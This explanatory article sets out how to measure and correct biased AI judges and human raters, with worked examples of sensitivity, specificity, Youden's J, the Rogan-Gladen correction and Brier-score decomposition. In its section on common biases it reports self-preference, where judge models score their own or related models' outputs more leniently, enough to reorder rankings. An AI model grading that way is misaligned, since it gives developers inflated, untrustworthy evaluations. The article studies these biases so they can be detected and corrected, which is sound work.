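# Getting reliable measurements from biased AI judges and human raters

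## What a biased judge is and what its scores are used for

An AI judge is a model, usually a large language model, that scores, grades or compares the output of other AI systems. Developers use judges to measure how often a chatbot answers correctly, to rank competing models, and to pick the examples on which the next model trains. Paid human raters do the same work. Both kinds of evaluator make mistakes, and many of those mistakes run in one direction. For example, a judge may pass too many wrong answers or pick the longer of two answers too often. An evaluator with errors like these is biased, and collecting more of its raw scores doesn't make them less misleading. Statistical methods can sometimes correct for the bias using a modest number of careful human labels, but in other cases developers have to stop using the evaluator.

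### Why models and paid raters grade AI output

Older automatic measures of text quality, such as BLEU for translation, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. According to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), these counts are no longer enough because they miss fluency, coherence and creativity, and because modern models produce open-ended text for which no single reference exists.

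People can assess such text, but slowly. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used 15 annotators and a lead from the data-labelling firm Toloka, at an average of $25 an hour, to build a seven-language test set for judges. Each comparison of two answers on five criteria, with written reasons, took 12 minutes and so cost about $5. Longer outputs take more time. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) needed roughly 800 human hours to label 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers and phones. Three people watched each recording independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

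By contrast, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) put the price of 1,000 judgments by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about $12. JEV, a service that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, charged about four cents for the same number. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a price gap of several hundred to one explains why models now do most of the grading and people mainly check the graders.

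### Bias, noise and discrimination

Checking a grader requires a reference label, the verdict that counts as correct. This label usually comes from careful humans, who can also be biased, or from something verifiable, such as a program that tests whether a text contains commas. A calibration set consists of items that have both a judge's score and a reference label.

Noise is error that varies unpredictably and averages out over repeated or independent judgments. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) measured it by giving two small, older OpenAI models the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. A majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports lower rates, between about 3% and 8%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5.

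Bias is error that goes in the same direction on average, either overall or for a certain kind of item, so repeating the scoring does not reduce it. The simplest form is a constant tendency to score lower than the reference (severity) or higher (leniency).

A judge can be biased and still be good at telling better items from worse ones. This ability, called discrimination, does not depend on the scale of the scores. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 short science answers, each against a checklist of ten elements. Its totals correlated 0.921 with the reference totals, but it credited each answer with 0.46 too many elements on average. Errors can also compress the scale. The three judges of images and text in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) overscored poor answers and underscored the best ones.

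High agreement with humans is therefore a weak justification for using a judge's raw scores. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), significance tests on uncorrected judge scores can show differences between systems where none exist. With rating-scale data, this risk was highest at the level of agreement conventionally called "almost perfect", and it disappeared only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

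### Averages, rankings and single items

How much any of this matters depends on what happens to the scores.

A judge's scores are often averaged to estimate the share of answers that are right or the share of conversations that break a safety policy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper from Meta, that such estimates feed into release decisions. Noise does little harm to these estimates because averaging over thousands of items reduces it, but a lenient judge inflates the average score by the full amount of its leniency.

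A judge that takes five points off every system still puts them in the right order, so uniform severity does no harm when the goal is a ranking. Biases that treat systems differently can do a lot of harm. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges re-decide 4,000 contests between nine chatbots that human users had already voted on. They compared each judge's ranking with the human one by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reached 0.89, with 2 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the opposite order from the human ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each reached 0.67 (6 pairs), and GPT-6 Luna reached 0.17 (15 pairs). Haiku and Flash-Lite, both low-cost models, matched the human ranking more closely than the two larger Anthropic models did. This shows only that their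 preferences are closer to those of the voters, who may themselves be wrong.

Han and Kim's data also show the difference between bias and noise. On 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference, they asked how many verdicts from an AI judge or from human voters it takes to reliably identify the winner of the full human vote. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human voters needed 50 or more on eight, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. But at every sample size tested, Opus failed to settle on the human winner in 8 pairs and Luna in 16. In many of those pairs the judge preferred the other chatbot, so collecting more of its verdicts would only confirm the wrong winner.

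*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports a smaller case of the same problem. Three different models came first on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, depending on which of five judges did the scoring. The panel as a whole ranked one Qwen model last, but that model tied for first when it was the judge. On a second benchmark, MindEval, four of the five judges produced the same order, so a ranking can stay the same when the judge changes, though this can't be assumed.

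Decisions about single items tolerate the least error in a judge's scores. A developer may use a judge to decide whether to send an answer to a customer, or whether to count a recording as a success when training an agent on it. Noise does as much harm as bias in these decisions. Sun and colleagues found that re-running the same judge on the same recordings, with some randomness in its output, flipped 6–9% of the verdicts but barely changed overall accuracy, because the flips cancelled out. They don't cancel in the same way in training, because each verdict becomes the label for one recording and isn't averaged with others.

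### The biases that researchers measure most often

Leniency is the tendency to pass bad work. Across the 27 judges that Sun and colleagues tested, wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. In a typical wrong pass, the agent had announced success without achieving it. A judge can also be too harsh. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which checked a judge's grading of legal answers, the judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%.

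Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. Mikhailov and colleagues found that twelve judges picked the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while humans did so in 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap between judges and humans reached 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. The effect can be small for strong judges. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 90.1% when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one.

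Position bias means that the order in which a judge sees two answers affects which one wins. It has nearly vanished in the best models but remains large in others. On two benchmarks, swapping the order changed about 1% of GPT-6 Astra's verdicts, but 8.7% and 28.3% of the older GPT-4.1 mini's. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that 55.4% of swaps changed the winner in a panel that included Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

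Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output or that of related models. Mikhailov and colleagues measured an advantage of 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even when a program could verify the requirements. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a requirement that the output had failed when the output was their own than when it came from an unrelated model. Because the measure compares the same judge's error rates, general leniency does not count as self-preference. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

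### What a judge's errors do to its pass rate

Two numbers describe how often a judge errs on pass-or-fail verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of good items it passes, and specificity is the share of bad items it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequences of these errors with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7.

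Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. This judge has a J of 0.6, and a perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0 and its verdicts carry no information. A judge with a J below 0 passes bad items at a higher rate than good ones.

The J values of real judges cover much of the range between 0 and 1. The rates that Sun and colleagues report give Claude Opus 4.8 a J of 0.80 on their full set of recordings and the small open model Qwen3-VL-30B a J of 0.46. On the 284 hardest recordings, J fell to 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.8 and almost zero for Qwen3-VL-30B, so J depends on the kind of item as well as the judge.

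Now suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 passes 54 of those 60. It also passes 30% of the 40 wrong answers, which makes 12. Its pass rate is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66,

or 66%, six points too high. Scoring more answers does not help. With 1,000 answers the pass rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, with 100,000 about 0.15 points, and the figure that it homes in on is 66%, not 60%.

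Subtracting six points from every later score would not correct the error, because the error changes with the share of answers that are right. If that share is θ, the pass rate is 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ, and the error is 0.3 − 0.4θ.

| Answers that are right | Judge's pass rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 20% | 42% | +22 |
| 40% | 54% | +14 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
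| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

The judge overstates a system's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. At 75%, the judge passes 30% of the 25 wrong answers in every hundred and fails 10% of the 75 right ones, so the two errors are 7.5 answers each and cancel. A weaker system produces more wrong answers for the judge to pass by mistake, and a stronger one produces more right answers for it to fail. Subtracting six points from every score would therefore give 36% for a system that is right 20% of the time and 78% for one that is right 90% of the time.

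A biased judge can still rank systems correctly if it errs at the same rates on each. Systems with true accuracies of 60% and 70% get pass rates of 66% and 72%, so the order is right but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six. Collot and colleagues show that the true gap is multiplied by exactly J. If the error rates differ between systems, the order can reverse. Suppose the weaker system comes from the same model family as the judge, and the judge fails only 50% of its wrong answers instead of 70%. The weaker system's pass rate becomes 54% + 20% = 74%, which is higher than the better system's 72%.

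How far a single verdict from the same judge can be trusted depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 60 of 100 answers are right, it passes 66, of which 12 (18%) are wrong. If only 20 are right, it passes 42, of which 24 (57%) are wrong, so a passed answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

The observed pass rate is a linear function of the true pass rate, so anyone who knows the two error rates can recover the true 60% from the observed 66%. Those error rates have to come from reference labels, which cost money, and they have to hold for the items being scored. When, then, should a biased evaluator's scores be corrected, supplemented with human labels, combined with other evaluators' scores, inverted, or discarded?

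## Which biases can be undone and which destroy information

Whether a correction can work depends on what information the judge's errors leave in the scores. If a harsh judge takes two points off every answer, anyone who learns the amount can add it back. But when a judge gives a good answer and a bad one the same score, that score doesn't show which is which. Zhang and Yang (2026) make this precise with a short formula in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*.

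### How a judge turns an answer into a score

Zhang and Yang write a judge's score as

score = g(w·z + b).

Here z lists the judge's assessments of an item on each criterion, such as accuracy and clarity. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, and w·z is the weighted sum. The offset b raises or lowers every sum by the same amount. The increasing function g converts the result to the judge's reporting scale, so a higher sum gets a higher score.

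Zhang and Yang use the formula to compare an old version of a judge with a new one. The same algebra works for comparing a judge with a reference, if the reference is also a weighted sum of the same assessments. Suppose five answers have accuracy and clarity ratings from 0 to 5, and the reference score is twice the accuracy plus the clarity. The last three columns give the scores of three judges, each of which differs from the reference in one way.

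| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Reference | Offset lowered by 2 | Weights swapped | Scale flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 9 |

A moved offset can be undone. The first judge is too severe by two points, so adding two points to each score restores the reference exactly. If g bends the scale, the correction is a curve instead of a constant. It inverts the judge's g to recover the sum, replaces the judge's offset with the reference's, and applies the reference's g. Zhang and Yang prove that this works whenever the two sets of weights are proportional. If the constant of proportionality is negative, the judge ranks everything backwards but has still lost no information, because a decreasing map recovers the reference.

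**Changed weights.** The second judge counts clarity twice and accuracy once. It scores C far above D, although D is better by the reference, and it gives B and D both a 6. No function of these scores can restore the reference order, because C belongs between B and D, and any function gives those two the same corrected score. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that if the weights are not proportional and the items are varied enough, some pairs keep their order and others reverse, so no increasing or decreasing map can restore the reference order.

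When a judge weights qualities differently from the reference, correcting its overall score requires additional information. If the judge reports separate scores for accuracy and clarity, a developer can combine them using the reference's weights. Length bias is similar because the judge gives weight to a property that the reference ignores. Length is easy to measure, so a correction that uses both the score and the length can succeed where one that uses only the score fails.

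**A flattened scale.** The third judge has the right weights and offset, but its g divides the sum by ten, adds 7.5 and rounds to a whole number. Before rounding, the five sums become 7.8, 8.1, 8.2, 8.4 and 8.9, so four of the answers score 8. Recalibration can change that 8 to another number, but all four answers will still have the same score. If the judge reported decimals, multiplying by ten would restore the differences, but it would also multiply any noise in the decimals by ten.

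Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of a set of research proposals the same score, but the number of defects it listed still differed between sound and flawed proposals. When a judge is replaced, Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if only the offset has moved, rescoring the items if their order has changed, and not using the new judge if its scale has collapsed.

Nobody observes the formula's z or w directly, so the data can show which kind of change occurred but not which criterion gained weight. The formula assumes that both scorers make the same assessments and only combine them differently. That assumption often failed in Zhang and Yang's data. For two of three pairs of judge versions, most score changes of a point or more came with a change in the defects that the judge cited. When a judge misses a flaw altogether, z itself is wrong, and adjusting w, b or g does not recover the missing information.

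### What recalibration does to a ranking

Recalibration can make scores more accurate without improving their order. The judge with swapped weights gives A to E scores of 3, 6, 11, 6 and 13. Suppose a developer fits a map from old scores to new ones that turns these into 4, 7, 8, 7 and 14. The average distance from the reference falls from 1.6 points to 1.0, but E still comes first, C second, B and D tie for third, and A comes last.

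Any strictly increasing map preserves the ranking of a judge's scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state that such a map leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so a judge that ranks well may still report badly wrong probabilities. Recalibrating with such a map is useful when a fixed cutoff or the number itself matters, as when a developer releases every answer with at least an 80% chance of being right. It doesn't change which answers are selected if the developer always takes the ten highest-scoring ones.

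### Calibration and discrimination

For judges that report probabilities, forecasters worked out how much of the error recalibration can remove. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), split it into three terms, which in the vocabulary used here are

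Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

To compute them, one groups the answers by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the share of answers in that group that are right. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, θ. Uncertainty is θ(1 − θ), which does not depend on the judge.

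Suppose a judge rates 100 answers. It gives 50 of them a 0.9 probability of being right, and 35 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.5, and 15 of those are right. The stated probabilities are 0.2 too high in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.2² = 0.04. The shares of right answers in the two groups, 70% and 30%, each differ from the overall 50% by 0.2, so discrimination is also 0.04. The Brier score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25.

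The first judge scores no better than one that answers 0.5 every time, which would also get 0.25, even though the answers the first judge rates highly are right more than twice as often as the others. Replacing its 0.9 with 0.7 and its 0.5 with 0.3 lowers its Brier score to 0.21. Siegert points out in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the terms of the decomposition are differences between Brier scores. The calibration error is the original score minus the recalibrated score, and the discrimination is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score.

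DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, proved that a similar split holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which forecasters can expect the best score only by stating the probability they believe. They call the second part refinement. Recalibration brings the calibration part to its best possible value and leaves refinement unchanged, provided it doesn't merge groups that the forecaster had kept apart. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert conclude that, in practice, statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve discrimination.

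Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of a good judge. DeGroot and Fienberg give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts the same chance of rain every day, equal to its long-run frequency. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. In *Calibeating* (2023), Foster and Hart argue that calibration should not be used to test expertise, because a forecaster can always make its calibration error arbitrarily small.

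*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that the split requires rounded probabilities, so analysts often have to alter the raw data first. It also notes that the estimated terms are biased relative to their large-sample values.

### Why a judge discriminates poorly

Low discrimination can mean that a judge doesn't know enough or that its verdicts are erratic. Averaging the verdicts reduces the erratic variation but can't supply the missing knowledge. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates these two causes for human forecasters.

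They illustrate the idea with a fair coin tossed twice, where the forecaster has to give the probability of two heads. The base rate is 0.25. A forecaster who sees the first toss should answer 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These answers vary with the outcome, and that variation is information. A forecaster who sees the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 0 or 0.6. This forecaster is biased, because the answers average 0.3 instead of 0.25. A third forecaster sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. This forecaster also answers 0 or 0.5 and is right on average, but the variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

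The full method assumes that an event happens when a hidden, normally distributed quantity is above zero, and that each forecaster acts on an imperfect impression of that quantity. Bias is the difference between the average impression and the average hidden quantity. Information is the covariance between the impression and the hidden quantity, and noise is the rest of the variance in the impression.

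Satopää and colleagues applied this to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, using forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Eliminating noise would have cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about 50%, eliminating bias would have cut them by about 25%, and complete information would have removed the remaining 25%. Training meant to reduce forecasters' biases improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

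Those proportions describe people predicting political events and may be quite different for AI judges. Satopää and colleagues also define noise more broadly than we have so far, as all variation unrelated to the outcome, including variation that a forecaster would repeat every time. In this sense, a judge that always favours answers with bullet points is noisy if bullet points have nothing to do with quality on that task. Running it 50 times would not help, although averaging it with judges that have other quirks might. Their definition includes overconfidence too, whereas Murphy's split treats it as part of the calibration error. If an evaluator's problem is reported as mostly noise, readers need to know which definition applies before paying for repeated runs.

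### A harsher prompt on SoundnessBench

The easiest way to deal with a lenient judge is to tell it to be stricter. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR between 2022 and 2026. Each proposal contains a hypothesis and an experimental plan but no results. The reference labels come from the soundness scores that ICLR reviewers gave the papers. Ho and colleagues kept only papers on which reviewers largely agreed and dropped those with middling scores, which left 641 sound proposals and 458 weak ones.

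Twelve models judged each proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, and the harsher one told the model to call a proposal weak unless the idea and the experimental design were clearly strong. With the harsher prompt, the average share of weak proposals that the models passed fell from 74.0% to 19.9%, but the share of sound proposals they passed also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%.

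The harsher prompt made the models much more reluctant to pass anything, but it barely changed how well the average judge separated sound proposals from weak ones. Youden's J, the gap between the pass rates for the two groups, was 0.918 + 0.260 − 1 = 0.18 under the standard prompt and 0.362 + 0.801 − 1 = 0.16 under the harsher one.

The average conceals large differences between models. J rose for six of them, fell for five and barely moved for one.

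| Judge | Sound passed, standard | Weak rejected, standard | J, standard | Sound passed, harsher | Weak rejected, harsher | J, harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 models | 91.8% | 26.0% | 0.18 | 36.2% | 80.1% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 64.6% | 0.39 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8% | 37.2% | 0.32 | 18.8% | 94.4% | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 28.2% | 0.25 | 66.4% | 72.2% | 0.39 |
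| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% | 19.7% | 0.18 | 60.4% | 76.4% | 0.37 |

J depends on a judge's threshold for passing research as well as its ability to tell weak research from strong. It is close to 0 for any judge that passes or rejects nearly everything, however good that ability is. A higher J under the harsher prompt is therefore not enough to conclude that Opus and Gemini 3 Flash got better at recognizing weak research.

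A standard calculation from signal detection theory separates a judge's leniency from its ability to tell sound proposals from weak ones. It assumes that the judge's impressions of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and that the judge passes whatever lies above a cutoff. The two pass rates then determine the distance between the curves, wherever the cutoff is. For Gemini 3 Flash, the distance is about 1.2 standard deviations under the standard prompt and 1.0 under the harsher one. For Opus, it falls from 1.3 to 1.0. Under these assumptions, neither model became better at telling the proposals apart. The harsher prompt moved their cutoffs, which had been far too lenient, to a more useful place. GPT-5.4 started with a more balanced cutoff, and the same prompt raised it so far that nothing passed.

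Moving a cutoff is still useful, since Opus filters better at a J of 0.39 than at 0.25. But a prompt is a crude way to move it, as the results for GPT-5.4 show. A developer can choose the cutoff directly on a calibration set if the judge gives graded scores. If the judge returns only pass or fail, the developer can only keep, reverse or ignore its verdicts, and none of these raises J when it is already positive.

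The benchmark's reviewers had seen the experimental results and the models had not, so Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers label 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still passed 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labeled weak, and the harsher prompt lowered the average J from 0.26 to 0.18. Macro F1, another common measure, rose from about 49% to 57% on the same verdicts, which Ho and colleagues interpret as better overall classification. But a judge that rejects more can gain on F1 without discriminating any better, because F1 depends on the mix of items and the researchers had judged roughly three quarters of these proposals unsound.

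The models' judgments did contain some relevant information. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The flaws it missed were mostly subtler, and no cutoff or recalibration map can add the missing information about them.

Verdicts with a J of 0.18 give little help in deciding on a single proposal, but over large batches they can still reveal a difference in quality, shrunk to 18% of its true size.

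## Correcting an average with the judge's error rates

Anyone who knows how often a judge passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones can undo that shrinkage. The method comes from disease screening. A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, 1978) gives the correction, which also applies to a judge that passes or fails answers.

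### From 66% back to 60%

With θ again standing for the share of answers that are right, the judge's pass rate, or raw rate, is

raw rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) = J × θ + 1 − specificity.

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / J.

The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passed 66% of answers when 60% were right. The formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60. It also corrects that judge's pass rates of 42% to 20% and 84% to 90%. If J is 0, the formula divides by zero, and no other formula can recover the share of right answers from the pass rate.

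The share of right answers in the calibration set doesn't matter, because the formula needs only the judge's pass rates on right and wrong answers from that set. Lee and colleagues simulated systems that were right half the time, with calibration sets in which 25% to 75% of the answers were right. The corrected rate stayed unbiased in every case, but estimates from the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a rival method, did not. The judge must still have the same error rates on the system being scored, which may be a different model from the one that produced the calibration answers.

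### What the correction costs in precision

Any mistake in the estimated error rates carries over to the corrected rate. Write p for the raw pass rate, s for sensitivity and t for specificity. If the judge scores n answers, and the calibration set has m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² · t(1 − t)/m₀ ] / J².

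The term with n is the ordinary sampling error of the pass rate. The other two terms reflect uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity, which matters most when most answers are right, and its specificity, which matters most when most are wrong.

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 answers, and the calibration set has 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The numerator is 0.000224 + 0.000324 + 0.000336 = 0.00088. Dividing by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.0025, so the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.05, or five points, compared with 1.5 points for the raw rate. The last two terms in the numerator come from the calibration set and account for three quarters of the variance, so judging more answers hardly helps, and even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error to 4.3 points.

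If the judge's specificity drops to 0.3, J drops to 0.2 and the judge passes 82% of the answers. The numerator barely changes, but J² falls from 0.36 to 0.04, so the standard error rises to 14 points. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly 32% to 88%. Even this interval is optimistic, because the variance formula is an approximation that works best when J is well measured. Here the estimate of J has a standard error of 0.055, so a developer might easily get 0.15 instead of 0.2, and dividing by 0.15 inflates the result by a third.

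In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded the answers that a small model, Gemma 3 12B, gave to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Mistral's J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, and the interval for Gemma's corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

### Estimates below 0 or above 1

The corrected rate is negative whenever the raw pass rate is below 1 − specificity, and above 1 whenever the raw pass rate is above the sensitivity. Neither is possible if all the rates are exact, but both happen with estimated rates.

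Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, corrected an HIV survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had tested positive. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Without that one false positive, the corrected prevalence would be 5.7%, and with a second it would be about −1%.

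The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces negative estimates with 0 and estimates above 1 with 1, as the code from Lee and colleagues does. Clipping always moves an impossible estimate closer to the truth, but it biases the average. When the true rate is near zero, for example, it removes errors on the low side and keeps those on the high side. If the judge with a J of 0.6 scores a system that gets everything wrong, the corrected rate varies around zero with a standard error of eight points, given the calibration set above, and clipping raises its average to about 3%. Clipping can also give two weak systems of different quality the same estimate of zero.

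Clipping can also hide a more serious problem. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, warn that an impossible estimate may mean that the error rates don't apply to the population under study, and suggest not applying the correction until someone has checked. But 4% of the corrected estimates were also out of range in about a million simulated surveys where the error rates did apply. Flor and colleagues prefer a Bayesian version of the correction, which describes θ and both error rates by probability distributions between 0 and 1 and so never needs clipping. In the simulations where the Rogan-Gladen estimate was out of range, the Bayesian estimate's errors were still centred near zero.

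### Confidence intervals and where to spend the labels

An ordinary 95% interval around the raw rate of 66% runs from 63% to 69% and misses the true rate of 60%. Lee and colleagues instead use an interval that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published in a veterinary journal in 2014. Their method adds an imaginary pass and an imaginary fail to each half of the calibration set, and about two of each to the judged answers. It then recalculates the corrected rate and its variance from the adjusted counts, shifts the centre slightly, and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The imaginary verdicts matter most for small calibration sets. If a judge passed all of 20 right answers, the unadjusted formula would assign no uncertainty to its sensitivity. For the running example, the interval is 50% to 70%.

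Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 values of θ. The interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of θ, while the adjusted interval contained it about 95% of the time. Flor and colleagues also found coverage close to 95% for Lang and Reiczigel's interval and for their own Bayesian one. Four older intervals, including Rogan and Gladen's, had coverage well below 95%. Three of them assume the error rates are known exactly.

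The intervals are wide on real data. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six older chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the calibration set. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of random splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. At that width, Alpaca-13B and FastChat-T5-3B, whose true win rates were 36% and 30%, would be hard to tell apart.

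A developer can narrow the interval by choosing which kind of answer to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten right and ten wrong answers to get rough error rates, and then dividing the remaining labels so that

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − t)/(1 − s)).

In the running example, the rule gives an almost even split of 94 wrong answers and 106 right ones. It makes more difference for a weak system. If only 10% of the answers are right, the judge passes 36%, and the rule puts 151 of the 200 labels on wrong answers. This lowers the standard error from 7.3 points with an even split to 6.2. The rule is meant for judges with low error rates, so it isn't optimal here. Minimizing the variance formula directly would put about 186 labels on wrong answers and lower the standard error to 5.8. The developer doesn't know which answers are wrong until someone labels them, so filling such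 a quota may require extra labels unless a labeled pool already exists.

### When human labels alone do better

The 200 labels in the running example could also estimate θ without a judge. If they came from a random sample of the system's answers, the share marked right would have a standard error of 3.5 points. That is smaller than the corrected judge estimate's standard error of five points, or the 4.3 points it could reach with unlimited judging.

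Lee and colleagues work out when the judge wins. With m human labels on a random sample, the human-only estimate has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m. If the same labels serve as the calibration set and judging is free, the corrected judge has a lower variance when

θ(1 − θ) > [ θ · s(1 − s) + (1 − θ) · t(1 − t) ] / J².

For the running example, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.38, so the judge loses. It would lose at any other θ too, because the inequality can hold for some θ only if √(s(1 − s)) + √(t(1 − t)) is less than J, and for this judge the sum is 0.76 and J is 0.6. To win at some θ, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above 0.854, which means a J above 0.71. If both are 0.9, the judge wins for systems that are right between 17% and 83% of the time.

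Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, and none met this standard, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons, even GPT-4.1 mini met it when the goal was to estimate GPT-4's win rate. Whether a judge meets the standard therefore depends on the task as well as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8's J of 0.80 on recordings of computer-using agents would be enough for agents that succeed about half the time, but its J of 0.40 on the hardest recordings would not be enough at any success rate.

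### When the raw rate is closer to the truth

The corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. Greiner (2003) raised this objection to using the correction in disease surveys in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator* and, according to Fiedler, supported it with a mathematical approximation and simulations.

Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The raw rate has a bias of p − θ and a small variance, while the corrected rate has little bias and a larger variance. The correction therefore lowers the mean squared error only if the squared bias it removes is larger than the variance it adds. The table compares three judges when 60% of the answers are right, again with 1,000 judged answers and 100 calibration items of each kind. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

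| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Raw pass rate | Typical error, raw | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 66% | 6 points | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 82% | 22 points | 14 points |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 52% | 8 points | 19 points |

Two of these judges have the same J, but the correction helps one and hurts the other. The judge with a specificity of 0.3 is so lenient that even a very noisy correction improves its estimate. The judge that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of answer makes errors that mostly cancel, so its raw rate happens to be close to the truth.

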